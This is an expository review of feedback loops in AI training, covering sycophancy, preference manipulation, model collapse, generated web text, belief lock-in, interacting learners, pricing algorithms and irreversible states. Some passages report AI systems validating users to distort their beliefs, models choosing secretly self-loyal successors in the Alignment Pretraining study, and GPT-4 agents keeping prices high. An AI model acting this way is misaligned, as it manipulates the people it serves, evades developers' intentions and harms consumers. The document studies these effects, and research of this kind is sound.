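*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that people reward agreement less consistently than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. In three public datasets of choices between chatbot replies, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

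When users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for agreement rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on replies, but was −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited participants in five countries to study diverse values. Ratings inside a chatbot app are probably more like the website votes, since both come from ordinary users.

A weak average preference for agreement can still matter if a model can identify the people who reward it, as one did with the 2% of simulated therapy users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. The experiment involved no retraining, but it shows that models already respond to information about who is asking.

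Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, in users' trust or in who gave feedback, so it may be external drift.

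*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models how a chatbot's agreement could change users' beliefs. In its simulations, a chatbot chooses replies that validate what the user already thinks. Even users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes can become confident of something false. This happens much less often to users who suspect the chatbot of sycophancy, but it still happens to some. There is little direct evidence for the remaining step in the loop, in which changed users give ratings that train the next model to change people further.

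### Which preferences should count

If a system changes what people want, they may later approve of it because of that change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences should then be used to judge the system.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate each showing at −100 now, but at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing scores 0. If the system shows him conspiracy theories in all three rounds, the first showing converts him, and the ratings he gives at the time add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes those ratings will therefore convert him, even though the three rounds score −300 by his original preferences.

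The numbers don't show whether the influence is bad, because they would fit just as well if the person dreaded the first week of an exercise programme and was later glad to have started. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging influence and find a problem with each.

| Preferences used to judge the system | Argument for | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | That is who lives through the moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
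| Those the person has at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Allows any influence that ends in approval |
| Those the person had at the start | Later changes of mind earn no credit | Can lock in early views, or still change the person |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | Leaves room for natural growth | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still cause unwanted influence |
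| Those at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | Rules out influence | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| Those behind the immediate reaction only | Gives no credit for later effects | Still rewards quick tricks, and limits what the system can do |
| One set chosen as correct | Gives no weight to manipulated preferences | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
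| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Harms the person by no standard they could hold | Often permits only inaction |

An assistant that acts on a person's initial preferences can change that person, because getting what they want may alter them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The assistant urges him to become one, but he dislikes the life once he has it. The assistant keeps him in that life anyway, because it is still acting on his original wish.

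The last standard in the table avoids this by giving every possible set of preferences a veto. But these include preferences a person would acquire only through manipulation, such as those of Bob the conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept very cautious systems or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They add that people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

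Changing the horizon, or how far ahead training counts rewards, does not remove the difficulty. Over two rounds, converting Bob scores no better than leaving him alone, so a short horizon removes that incentive. But clickbait earns reward immediately and loses users' trust only later, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Long horizons, however, can create an incentive to change users. Carroll and colleagues prove this in a simple setting with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average than the unchanged person ever could, changing them is the best policy once the horizon is long enough, because the initial loss of reward is spread over more rounds.

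Collecting fresh ratings after each release doesn't solve the problem either, because earlier versions of the model have already influenced the people giving them. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he asks for more of them, and a model retrained on his new ratings supplies them. Retraining has then reached a stable point, where the model fits Bob's current preferences and keeps them from changing.

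## Language models trained on text that earlier models wrote or influenced

One model can shape the next even if developers never train on users' ratings. Language models learn mainly from text, much of it collected from the web, and earlier models affect that text. People publish what chatbots write, and people who read a lot of chatbot output may start to write like it. Journalists, researchers and novelists describe how AI systems behave. Developers can also train on stored conversations between users and a chatbot. Deleting the chatbot's replies from a conversation does not fully remove its influence, because most of the user's messages respond to earlier replies.

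### How a rare item disappears

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) introduced the term "model collapse" for what can happen when each model trains on the output of the one before. The models first lose the rare parts of the original data, and later most of its variety.

Suppose a collection holds 100 recipes, and one of them uses quince. A model that learns the collection perfectly writes a quince recipe 1% of the time. It writes 100 new recipes, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them uses quince is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the next model gives quince a probability of zero, and no later model will write a quince recipe. If two of the 100 recipes use quince, its share doubles to 2%, but it could still vanish in the next round. The chance that quince has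 disappeared is 53% after two rounds, and it keeps rising. In the long run, there is a 99% chance that quince is gone and a 1% chance that every recipe uses it.

This is the case a = 0 and b = 1 in the rule z = a + bθ. The share of quince recipes stays the same on average, so nothing pulls it back to 1% after a chance rise or fall. These chance changes stop only at 0% or 100%, so the share eventually ends at one of them.

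Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of training on model-written text using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they first trained further on Wikipedia text. The model read each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote the next 64, and the next model trained on those continuations. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The model trained on real text scored 34, meaning it was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Over nine generations without any of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each new training set also included a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

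The setup probably exaggerated the effect. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for likely sequences, so they dropped unusual wording even before any was lost by chance.

Collapse to a single item would also take a very long time with realistic amounts of data. *Position* (2025) points out that in the simple resampling model, the expected number of generations before this happens grows in proportion to the size of each training set, so total collapse is "virtually no present threat" for modern training sets. Rare items are less safe, since one that appears once in a collection has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round, whether the collection holds a hundred items or a trillion.

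### Replacing old data or keeping it

The quince example assumes that each new dataset replaces the last. If developers keep the 100 original recipes and add 100 generated ones, quince makes up at least 0.5% of the collection, so the next model can still write about it.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two practices. They calculated the exact error for models that fit a straight-line relation to noisy data. The table gives this error as a multiple of the first model's error.

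| Number of models so far | Each dataset replaces the last | Replaced, but each dataset is larger | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In the middle column, the tenth dataset is ten times the size of the first but consists entirely of the previous model's output. The error grows more slowly, but still without limit. When developers keep all the data, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of it, so that batch's random errors move the model a tenth as far as the first batch's did and add a hundredth as much squared error. Relative to the first batch's squared error, the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

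Experiments with small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) gave a similar result. Error on test stories rose when generated stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when the researchers kept both. However, the "real" data was TinyStories, a set of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. In a test on pictures of faces, keeping the old data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

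Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, had already studied a third arrangement, in which every training set contains the same share of real data. They prove that retraining stays close to the best available model if the first model is good enough and the real share is large enough. In their experiments, image generators trained only on their own output got steadily worse, while those trained on an equal mix of real and generated faces did about as well as those trained on real faces alone.

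These studies therefore seem to conflict mostly because some replace earlier data while others accumulate it. Accumulation is closer to actual practice. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion, presumably adding to the human-written text it already had.

Some disagreement remains because researchers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a chain of models avoids collapse if its error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would have given. In the straight-line example, ten batches of real data would cut the error to 0.1, while one real batch and nine generated ones raise it to 1.55. This is collapse only by the second definition,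 because the error is about 15 times what real data would have given. The difference in definitions may explain why *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, and why *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that collapse persists when real and generated data are mixed.

### How long the first model's errors last

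These studies mostly concern random errors that build up from one generation to the next. Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* asks instead how long a mistake in the first model survives. It assumes unlimited data, so nothing disappears by chance, and each new model reproduces the word probabilities of its training text exactly. In round t, a share λₜ of that text comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text. If Pₜ is the model's probability for some next word and P* is the probability in human text, then

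Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λₜ(Pₜ − P*).

The equation z = a + bθ applies again here, with b = λₜ. Suppose the first model gives a word a probability of 10% where human writers use it 4% of the time. If three-quarters of each training set is generated, the 6-point error shrinks to 4.5 points after one round, 3.4 after two, and 0.3 after ten. Any fixed share of human text is enough to remove the error eventually.

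The human share can even shrink towards zero, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. Hardt proves that the first model's influence vanishes only if the human shares of all the rounds add up to infinity, or if one round uses no generated text. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum, and the error disappears, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, and half of the original error remains forever.

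Keeping old generated text makes the correction much slower. Suppose a quarter of each round's new text is human. If developers train only on the new text, 5.6% of the first model's error remains after ten rounds. If they also keep all earlier text, and the first training set was as large as one round's additions, 59% remains after ten rounds, and reaching 5.6% would take about 140,000 rounds. When all text is kept, the error after t rounds falls in proportion to t^(−f), where f is the human share of the new text.

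Accumulating data protects against random loss but also preserves old mistakes. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start from a clean dataset, so accumulation preserves little error beyond the noise in the first batch. Hardt's first dataset may already be distorted, in which case every model trained on it adds text with the same distortion.

Hardt's result also depends on each model writing exactly like its training text, which chatbots don't do. After a model's initial training on text, developers put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and changes its style. Suppose people use a word 4 times per 100,000, and post-training adds 6 uses to whatever rate each model learned from text. If a quarter of the training text comes from the latest model and the rest from people, the next model's rate is 9 + 0.25θ, where θ is the latest model's rate. Over successive versions, the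 rate settles at 12 rather than 4. If three-quarters of the text is generated, it settles at 28. Fresh human text keeps the excess from growing without limit but can't remove it, because post-training adds to the rate again with every version.

### How much of the web models now write

In the largest recent measurement, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

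This figure covers all the pages in the archive, including old ones that are still online. The share among new pages is higher. Visokay and colleagues cite an estimate by Dolezal and colleagues of about 35% for new English-language pages by mid-2025. They also cite the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the share among new English-language articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. The share across the whole archive can keep rising even if the share among new pages has levelled off, because new pages still contain more generated text than old ones.

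All these figures depend on software that estimates whether a person or a model wrote a text. Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms by running their main detector on pages from before 2022, when models wrote almost nothing on the web. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. On test collections, it detected about 73% of machine-written texts in English but only 36% in other languages.

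The researchers correct for both missed pages and false alarms. They estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contain generated text, or 328 of every 1,000. The two detectors they combined for English would catch about 238 of these and wrongly flag 30 others, so the raw count of 268 would be too low. The two detectors also tend to miss the same generated texts, which makes even the corrected estimate too low. The estimate for pages without any English is 17.0%, but it depends heavily on the detector catching 36% of generated text, a rate that comes from tests on text by models from around 2023. If the detector catches twice as large a share of newer text, the true figure could be about half as high.

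Generated text is also spread unevenly, appearing on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Sites that other sites rarely link to, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, account for nearly four-fifths of the increase in generated text since 2021. Such sites may hold much of the web's rare and local information, which model collapse removes first.

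A 24% share of pages is close to the one-quarter in the word-frequency example, where the loop made the excess a third larger than post-training alone would have. The comparison is rough because developers filter web text and weight sources differently, and because the generated pages come from many developers' models of different ages.

### People who write and speak like chatbots

A detector can't measure the second route, in which people pick up a chatbot's habits and then write for themselves. Speech gives better evidence, since people mostly talk without a chatbot's help. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) studied recorded talks on the YouTube channels of academic institutions and found that speakers used "delve" and other words typical of ChatGPT more often after its release. But some speakers may have been reading from scripts a chatbot had drafted, and some of the words may have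 been spreading for other reasons.

When people imitate a model's word use, less human text is independent of the model. If a quarter of the training text is generated and a tenth of the human writing follows the latest model's word use, the feedback rises from 0.25 to 0.325. In the earlier example, the word would settle at 12.9 uses per 100,000 instead of 12. This change is small, but the calculation assumes that people follow only the newest model. If they keep habits they picked up from older models, the human baseline itself moves, and training on fresh human text no longer returns the word to its original frequency.

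If people now write more like chatbots, a detector will flag more human writing as generated than it did before 2022, which would make generated text harder to count. Visokay and colleagues let the false-alarm rate change over time in their calculations, but could measure it on web pages only for the earlier years.

### Training data about how AI behaves

Articles about a chatbot's misbehaviour become training data for its successors. Some researchers worry that a model trained on many accounts of deceptive or power-seeking AI will learn to predict such behaviour from AI assistants, and will then behave that way when it acts as one.

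In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

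The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it choices between two actions. In one question, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned action, the one that went against their developers' intentions.

| Training text | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
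|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and only the good examples' effect carried over to questions the documents had not covered. The evidence that ordinary web text makes models worse therefore comes mainly from the filtered model. But the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including neutral discussion of AI, so that model may have answered differently because it knew less about the subject.

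Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI. Contrary to the hypothesis, the model trained on extra accounts of bad behaviour did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to recognize it.

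The models were small, and choosing between two written answers is much simpler than acting over a long task. Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers did not repeat each run with different random starting points. The experiment also covers only half of the loop, the effect of text on behaviour. To estimate b, researchers would also need to know how much more people write about AI misbehaviour when a model misbehaves, and what share of the next training set that writing makes up. Developers may be able to outweigh that writing by adding good examples, even late in training. Adding them only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with misaligned choices at 15% after post-training, compared with 13%.

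### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a model learns beliefs from its users, repeats them with apparent authority, and then learns them again from users who have become more confident in them. They predict that this loop can entrench false beliefs across a whole population.

In their mathematical model, n users try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each keeps collecting noisy evidence about it. The AI gives each user's belief a weight m, and each user gives the AI's answer a weight u. The users treat that answer as independent evidence, although it contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. Each time beliefs pass from the users to the AI and back, the confidence that comes from old evidence is multiplied by n × m × u. If this product is below 1, new evidence gradually outweighs the old, and everyone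 converges on the truth. If it is above 1, confidence in the old evidence grows exponentially, new evidence hardly counts, and the errors in the earliest measurements become permanent.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 cross the threshold, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. But they acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the number of opinions grows. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, the weight it gives each user, m, is 1/n. Lock-in then requires u to be above 1, so users would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem also shows only that the group won't settle on exactly the right value. The permanent mistake may be small when many users' early errors average out.

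The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on a political or social topic. In each round, these agents consulted an "authority", another copy that had read and summarized all their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one run, opinions that started out divided were almost identical after 200 rounds. However, the agents received no new evidence and were told how far to trust the authority, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen, not how likely it is.

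Qiu and colleagues looked for this effect in WildChat, a public set of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the diversity of the ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. If newer models feed users' beliefs back to them, diversity should start to fall faster when a new version replaces an old one. It did so at all three version changes they could study. Over the whole period, however, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.

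Following individual heavy users reduces the risk that a change in who was using the site explains the drop, but the result was weaker when the researchers did this. All six measures then pointed towards less diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not (p = 0.07). A new version can also change what people write for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, such as handling some tasks better. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. They suggest a randomized test with a browser extension that alters chatbots' replies, similar to the one that measured Google's influence on clicks.

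## Several learners that retrain on data shaped by one another

A language model learns from web text that includes the output of many developers' models, not only its own predecessors. Similarly, several navigation apps forecast delays on the same roads, and several banks lend to the same applicants, so each company retrains on data that its rivals' models helped to shape. Retraining can then diverge even if each company's model would converge without its rivals' influence on the data.

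### Two learners

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the distribution map to several developers. With n developers, the data that developer i collects follow Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ), which depends on every deployed model. The subscripts on θ now number the developers instead of the rounds. At a joint stable point, each developer's model has the lowest loss on the data that developer collects while all the models are deployed, so retraining leaves every model unchanged.

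A Nash equilibrium, the counterpart of an optimal point, is a set of models where no developer could lower its loss by changing only its own model, even after the data responded. The two ideas coincide if each model affects only the other developers' data, but otherwise they usually differ.

Suppose two video platforms show the same cooking series. When one platform predicts longer watch times, it promotes the series more. The series becomes better known, so people on the other platform watch it for longer too. If each platform's prediction affects only the other's viewers, the watch times are

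z₁ = a + cθ₂ and z₂ = a + cθ₁.

With a = 1 and c = 0.5, the joint stable point is 2 for both platforms. If the first platform starts at 0 and the second at 2, and both retrain at once, the pairs of models are (0, 2), (2, 1), (1.5, 2) and (2, 1.75). The error alternates between the platforms and halves each round. For other values of c, each round multiplies the error by c, so the joint loop converges only if the size of c is below 1. If the platforms affect each other by different amounts, the product of the two effects must be below 1 in size. One-way influence can't create a runaway loop because one of the effects is zero, which makes the product zero.

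If each platform's prediction also affects its own viewers, then z₁ = a + bθ₁ + cθ₂, and likewise for the second platform. Each round of retraining multiplies the two models' average deviation from the joint stable point by b + c, and the difference between them by b − c. Retraining converges from any starting point only if both multipliers are below 1 in absolute value.

| b | c | b + c | b − c | Result |
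|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | both models settle |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | both models run away together |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | the models move apart |

When a is 1 and b and c are both 0.6, either platform's model would settle if the other platform stopped retraining. For example, if the second platform kept its model at 0, the first platform's model would approach 2.5. But if both start at 0 and keep retraining, their models go through 0, 1, 2.2 and 3.64, as in the earlier runaway loop with b = 1.2. The models also keep growing if the platforms take turns, each waiting until the other's model has settled. The first reaches 2.5, the second reaches 6.25, and the first then climbs to 11.9.

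c could be negative if the platforms compete for the same viewers' time. With b = 0.6 and c = −0.6, models at 1.1 and 0.9 move to 1.12 and 0.88, and the difference keeps growing until one platform hardly shows the series.

Adding learners makes convergence harder if each one adds its own influence on the data. With n platforms and positive effects, retraining converges only if b + (n − 1)c is below 1, where b is a platform's effect on its own data and c is its effect on each other platform's data. If b is 0.5 and c is 0.1, five platforms converge because the sum is 0.9, but seven diverge because it is 1.1.

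Splitting one company's influence among several doesn't necessarily remove the problem either. Suppose four navigation apps each guide a quarter of the drivers on the road where the delay was 1 − 1.2θ. Each app's forecast then affects the delay with a coefficient of only −0.3. If all four start with the same forecast and retrain on the same days, the swings grow exactly as they did with a single app. If they retrain one after another, the swings die out, because each app responds to corrections the others have already made.

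### What many learners converge to

Narang and colleagues prove that exact retraining by all developers converges to a single joint stable point if

√(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₙ²) < 1.

Here ρᵢ is the feedback strength for developer i's data, measured against a change in the whole set of models. For the two platforms, each ρᵢ is √(b² + c²). When b and c are equal and positive, the condition becomes b + c < 1, which is the exact limit for convergence. When b is 0, the condition requires c to be below 0.71, although the loop converges for any c below 1. With 25 equally affected developers, each ρᵢ would have to be below 0.2.

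Reaching a Nash equilibrium takes stronger assumptions. Narang and colleagues assume that the combined feedback strength is below ½ and that the data's response meets a further condition. Developers also have to account for their own effect on the data, which ordinary retraining ignores.

The researchers compared the Nash equilibrium with the joint stable point in a simulation of Uber and Lyft, based on ride records from 11 locations in Boston. They assumed that a 50% rise in price would cut demand by 75%. The companies' combined score, which was mostly revenue, was 90% of the best possible at the Nash equilibrium and 83% at the joint stable point. This benchmark doesn't account for passengers. When the companies took each other's effects into account as well as their own, both earned more, but at most locations fares rose and demand fell.

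*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners that predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds forecasting a price that their trades affect. The outcome moves away from their predictions. Each learner divides a total weight of 1 among several features and shifts the weights after every round to reduce its error. If the shifts are small enough, the models converge to the joint stable point, which in this setup also gives the lowest total loss.

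For any fixed learning rate, however, the models can become chaotic once the learners' combined influence, L, is large enough. Chaos here means that infinitely many starting points have paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again. In one simulation, the stable weight on the first feature is 0.7, L is 14 and the learning rate is 0.05. Starting from 0.2, the weight moves to 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472, and it doesn't settle.

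At that learning rate, the simulation's formula draws nearby models to the stable point only while L is below about 8.5. If each learner adds 1 to L, eight learners can settle, but fourteen can settle only if they lower the rate to about 0.03. The same chaos occurs when a single learner has all the influence, so the cause is the total influence on the outcome rather than competition.

Farina and Perdomo extend their no-regret theorem to many developers without assuming any limit on influence. If every developer has sublinear static regret, a random choice among the rounds approaches a joint stable mixture, in which no developer could do noticeably better by switching to a single model.

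This mixture works only if all the deployed models come from the same randomly chosen round. Suppose two developers each predict an outcome that equals the other's model, and both models are 0 in half the rounds and 1 in the rest. If the developers use the same round, every prediction is correct. If they choose rounds separately, their models differ half the time and their squared error averages 0.5. Either developer could then lower its error to 0.25 by always predicting 0.5, so the separate choices aren't stable.

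### Pricing algorithms

A seller's sales depend on its rival's price, so when two sellers use pricing algorithms, each algorithm's prices shape the data the other learns from. Regulators worry that such algorithms could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that sometimes learned to cooperate in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. They simulated two sellers with similar products, each costing 1 to supply. Under the simulation's demand formula, sellers competing in a single round would charge about 1.47, while one owner of both products would charge about 1.92 and earn about 50% more profit. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer explain in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that the algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price. The algorithms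 responded to a price cut with several rounds of low prices, which made undercutting less profitable.

Critics doubted this would happen in real markets, because Q-learning needs long and costly training and competitors can exploit it. The result also depends on how the algorithms explore and whether both sellers use the same algorithm, according to research cited by Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) in *How language model agents reshape price competition*.

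Bichler and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the cheaper seller makes every sale and sellers with equal prices split the sales. They tried all 28 pairings of seven standard learning algorithms, excluding Q-learning, for ten million rounds each. In 25 pairings, prices ended close to cost. But when the algorithms learned only from their own profits, prices typically took about 600,000 rounds to get there, or 68 years at one price change an hour.

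Both sellers in this market can have low static regret and still charge high prices. Prices must fall close to cost if both sellers meet a stricter standard, low swap regret. A seller has low swap regret if it couldn't have earned much more by replacing every use of one price with another.

Language models can start setting prices without such training. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the market from the Q-learning study and told them to maximize long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was a computer. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next decision. The researchers tested two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each.

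Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The one that repeated the goal of making a profit brought total profits close to those of a monopoly. The other, which pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices than the first. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices, which suggests that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. Agents based on the newer GPT-5.2 also charged high prices.

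The models' parameters stayed fixed in this experiment, so the agents adapted only through the price history and their notes. Developers therefore can't assume that two deployed models will stop influencing each other between retrainings.

The information agents receive can affect the prices they settle on. In the market where the cheaper seller makes every sale, Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history, including the rival's prices, and chose a single price every round. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and chose a range of prices with probabilities every 25 or 50 rounds, moved close to the competitive price. Further tests in the market with similar products suggested that hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history mattered more than whether agents chose a single price or a range. Each version had only five runs,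 and results varied widely.

Sellers may still have a reason to adopt agents that compete. Over 2,000 rounds, the agents that worked from summaries earned 71–72% of total profit against four standard algorithms, mainly by undercutting those algorithms while they were still learning. An agent that saw full histories could also get a simple competitor to raise its price. In one run, the competitor was a rule that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. The agent matched the rule's price from the third round, so both kept making sales, and both reached the maximum price by round 21.

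Besides keeping prices high, sellers can avoid competition by dividing the market, as language-model agents that sold several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

Field evidence is harder to interpret because companies choose whether to adopt pricing software. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that markups grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing. Those companies may have differed from the others in ways that also raised their markups. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted pricing algorithms. This fits the idea that the algorithms affect each other, but the researchers had to infer adoption dates from changes in how the stations set prices.

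### Language models that learn from one another

Language models can pass habits to one another through training text. Suppose that only the first developer's post-training adds 6 uses of the word that people use 4 times per 100,000. If a quarter of each developer's training text is generated, split equally between the two models, repeated retraining settles at 11 uses for the first model and 5 for the second. If three-quarters is generated, the rates are 19 and 13, although the second developer did nothing to encourage the word. As with a single model, a fixed share of human text prevents a runaway loop, because b + c equals the generated share and so stays below 1.

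Learning from another model can also preserve rare items. In the quince example, a model that trains on 100 generated recipes has a 37% chance of losing quince in the first round. If two models each write 100 recipes and both successors train on all 200, the chance falls to 13%, but both then lose quince together. If they train separately, there is a 46% chance that exactly one loses quince, and that model could relearn it from the other's recipes.

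Some of this influence runs only one way. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small models on stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The small models could pick up patterns from the GPT models, but a loop would form only if the small models' text entered the training data of later GPT models.

A shared provider could connect competing sellers' pricing agents more directly by training its next model on conversations with both. One seller's history could then affect the other's future prices. Fish and colleagues prevented this by using a service that excluded their queries from training, but leave open how serious the risk would be elsewhere.

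### Why one developer's logs are not enough

For the two video platforms with b = c = 0.6, the first platform's log contains the models 0, 1 and 2.2. The three-model formula gives 1.2, which the developers could mistake for their own model's effect. If they instead test two predictions on randomly chosen groups of viewers, the other platform's model affects both groups equally, so its influence cancels out in the comparison. The developers then correctly measure b as 0.6, and may conclude that retraining is safe.

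The difference between 1.2 and 0.6 doesn't prove that the other platform is responsible, because external drift could have produced the same log. A short test also misses the first platform's effect on its own data through the other platform. A 1-unit change in the first platform's prediction changes the other platform's next model by 0.6, which then changes the first platform's data by 0.36.

To measure c, the first platform needs to know what the other one deployed. Narang and colleagues assume that all developers can see one another's models, and in one of their methods each developer adds random changes to its own model. Suppose each platform randomly raises or lowers its prediction by 1 every week. The first platform's watch time rises by 1.2 when both raise their predictions, and the effects cancel when one raises its prediction and the other lowers it. Developers who know both platforms'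 changes can separate b from c.

They would still know only how the two models affect their own data. The first platform's effect on the other's viewers appears in the other's logs. If b₁ and c₁ are the effects on the first platform's data and b₂ and c₂ those on the second's, and all are positive with b₁ and b₂ below 1, simultaneous retraining converges only if

c₁c₂ < (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂).

In the example, the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.16. In this simple case, the platforms could discover the problem by sharing their schedules of random changes and these four estimates, without exchanging user records or model parameters.

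Competing sellers have a reason not to share such information. Seeing a rival's prices helped the language-model agents keep their own prices high. Fish and colleagues also cite a law firm's warning that regulators could treat public details of a pricing algorithm as communication between competitors. A regulator or independent auditor could instead collect the test results from both sellers and calculate the joint effect without showing either seller the other's data.

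## Irreversible actions and states that retraining cannot leave

If an auditor finds that two platforms' models are diverging, the platforms can stop retraining and go back to earlier versions. Both this remedy and retraining depend on developers having another chance and data that shows what went wrong, but some actions remove one or the other.

### Trap states and the two-worlds argument

A trap state is a state from which no policy can recover the value available before the learner entered it. Suppose a learner must first choose between two actions, A and B. In one world, A leads to a reward of 1 in every round, and B leads to a reward of 0 forever, whatever the learner does next. In a second world, the rewards for A and B are swapped.

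The learner cannot tell the two worlds apart before its first action. If it chooses A with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Over 1,000 rounds, every learner has an expected regret of at least 500 in one of the worlds. The opponent who never forgave a bad first action caused a similar loss, but that opponent was tailored to the learner, whereas these two worlds are the same for every learner.

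More training data after the wrong choice doesn't help. The learner soon has enough data to identify which world it is in, and its next version predicts the reward of 0 perfectly. No action now earns more than any other, so static regret stops growing, while policy regret rises by 1 every round. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They point out that some published measures of regret count an agent in Hell as successful, because no agent could do better from there.

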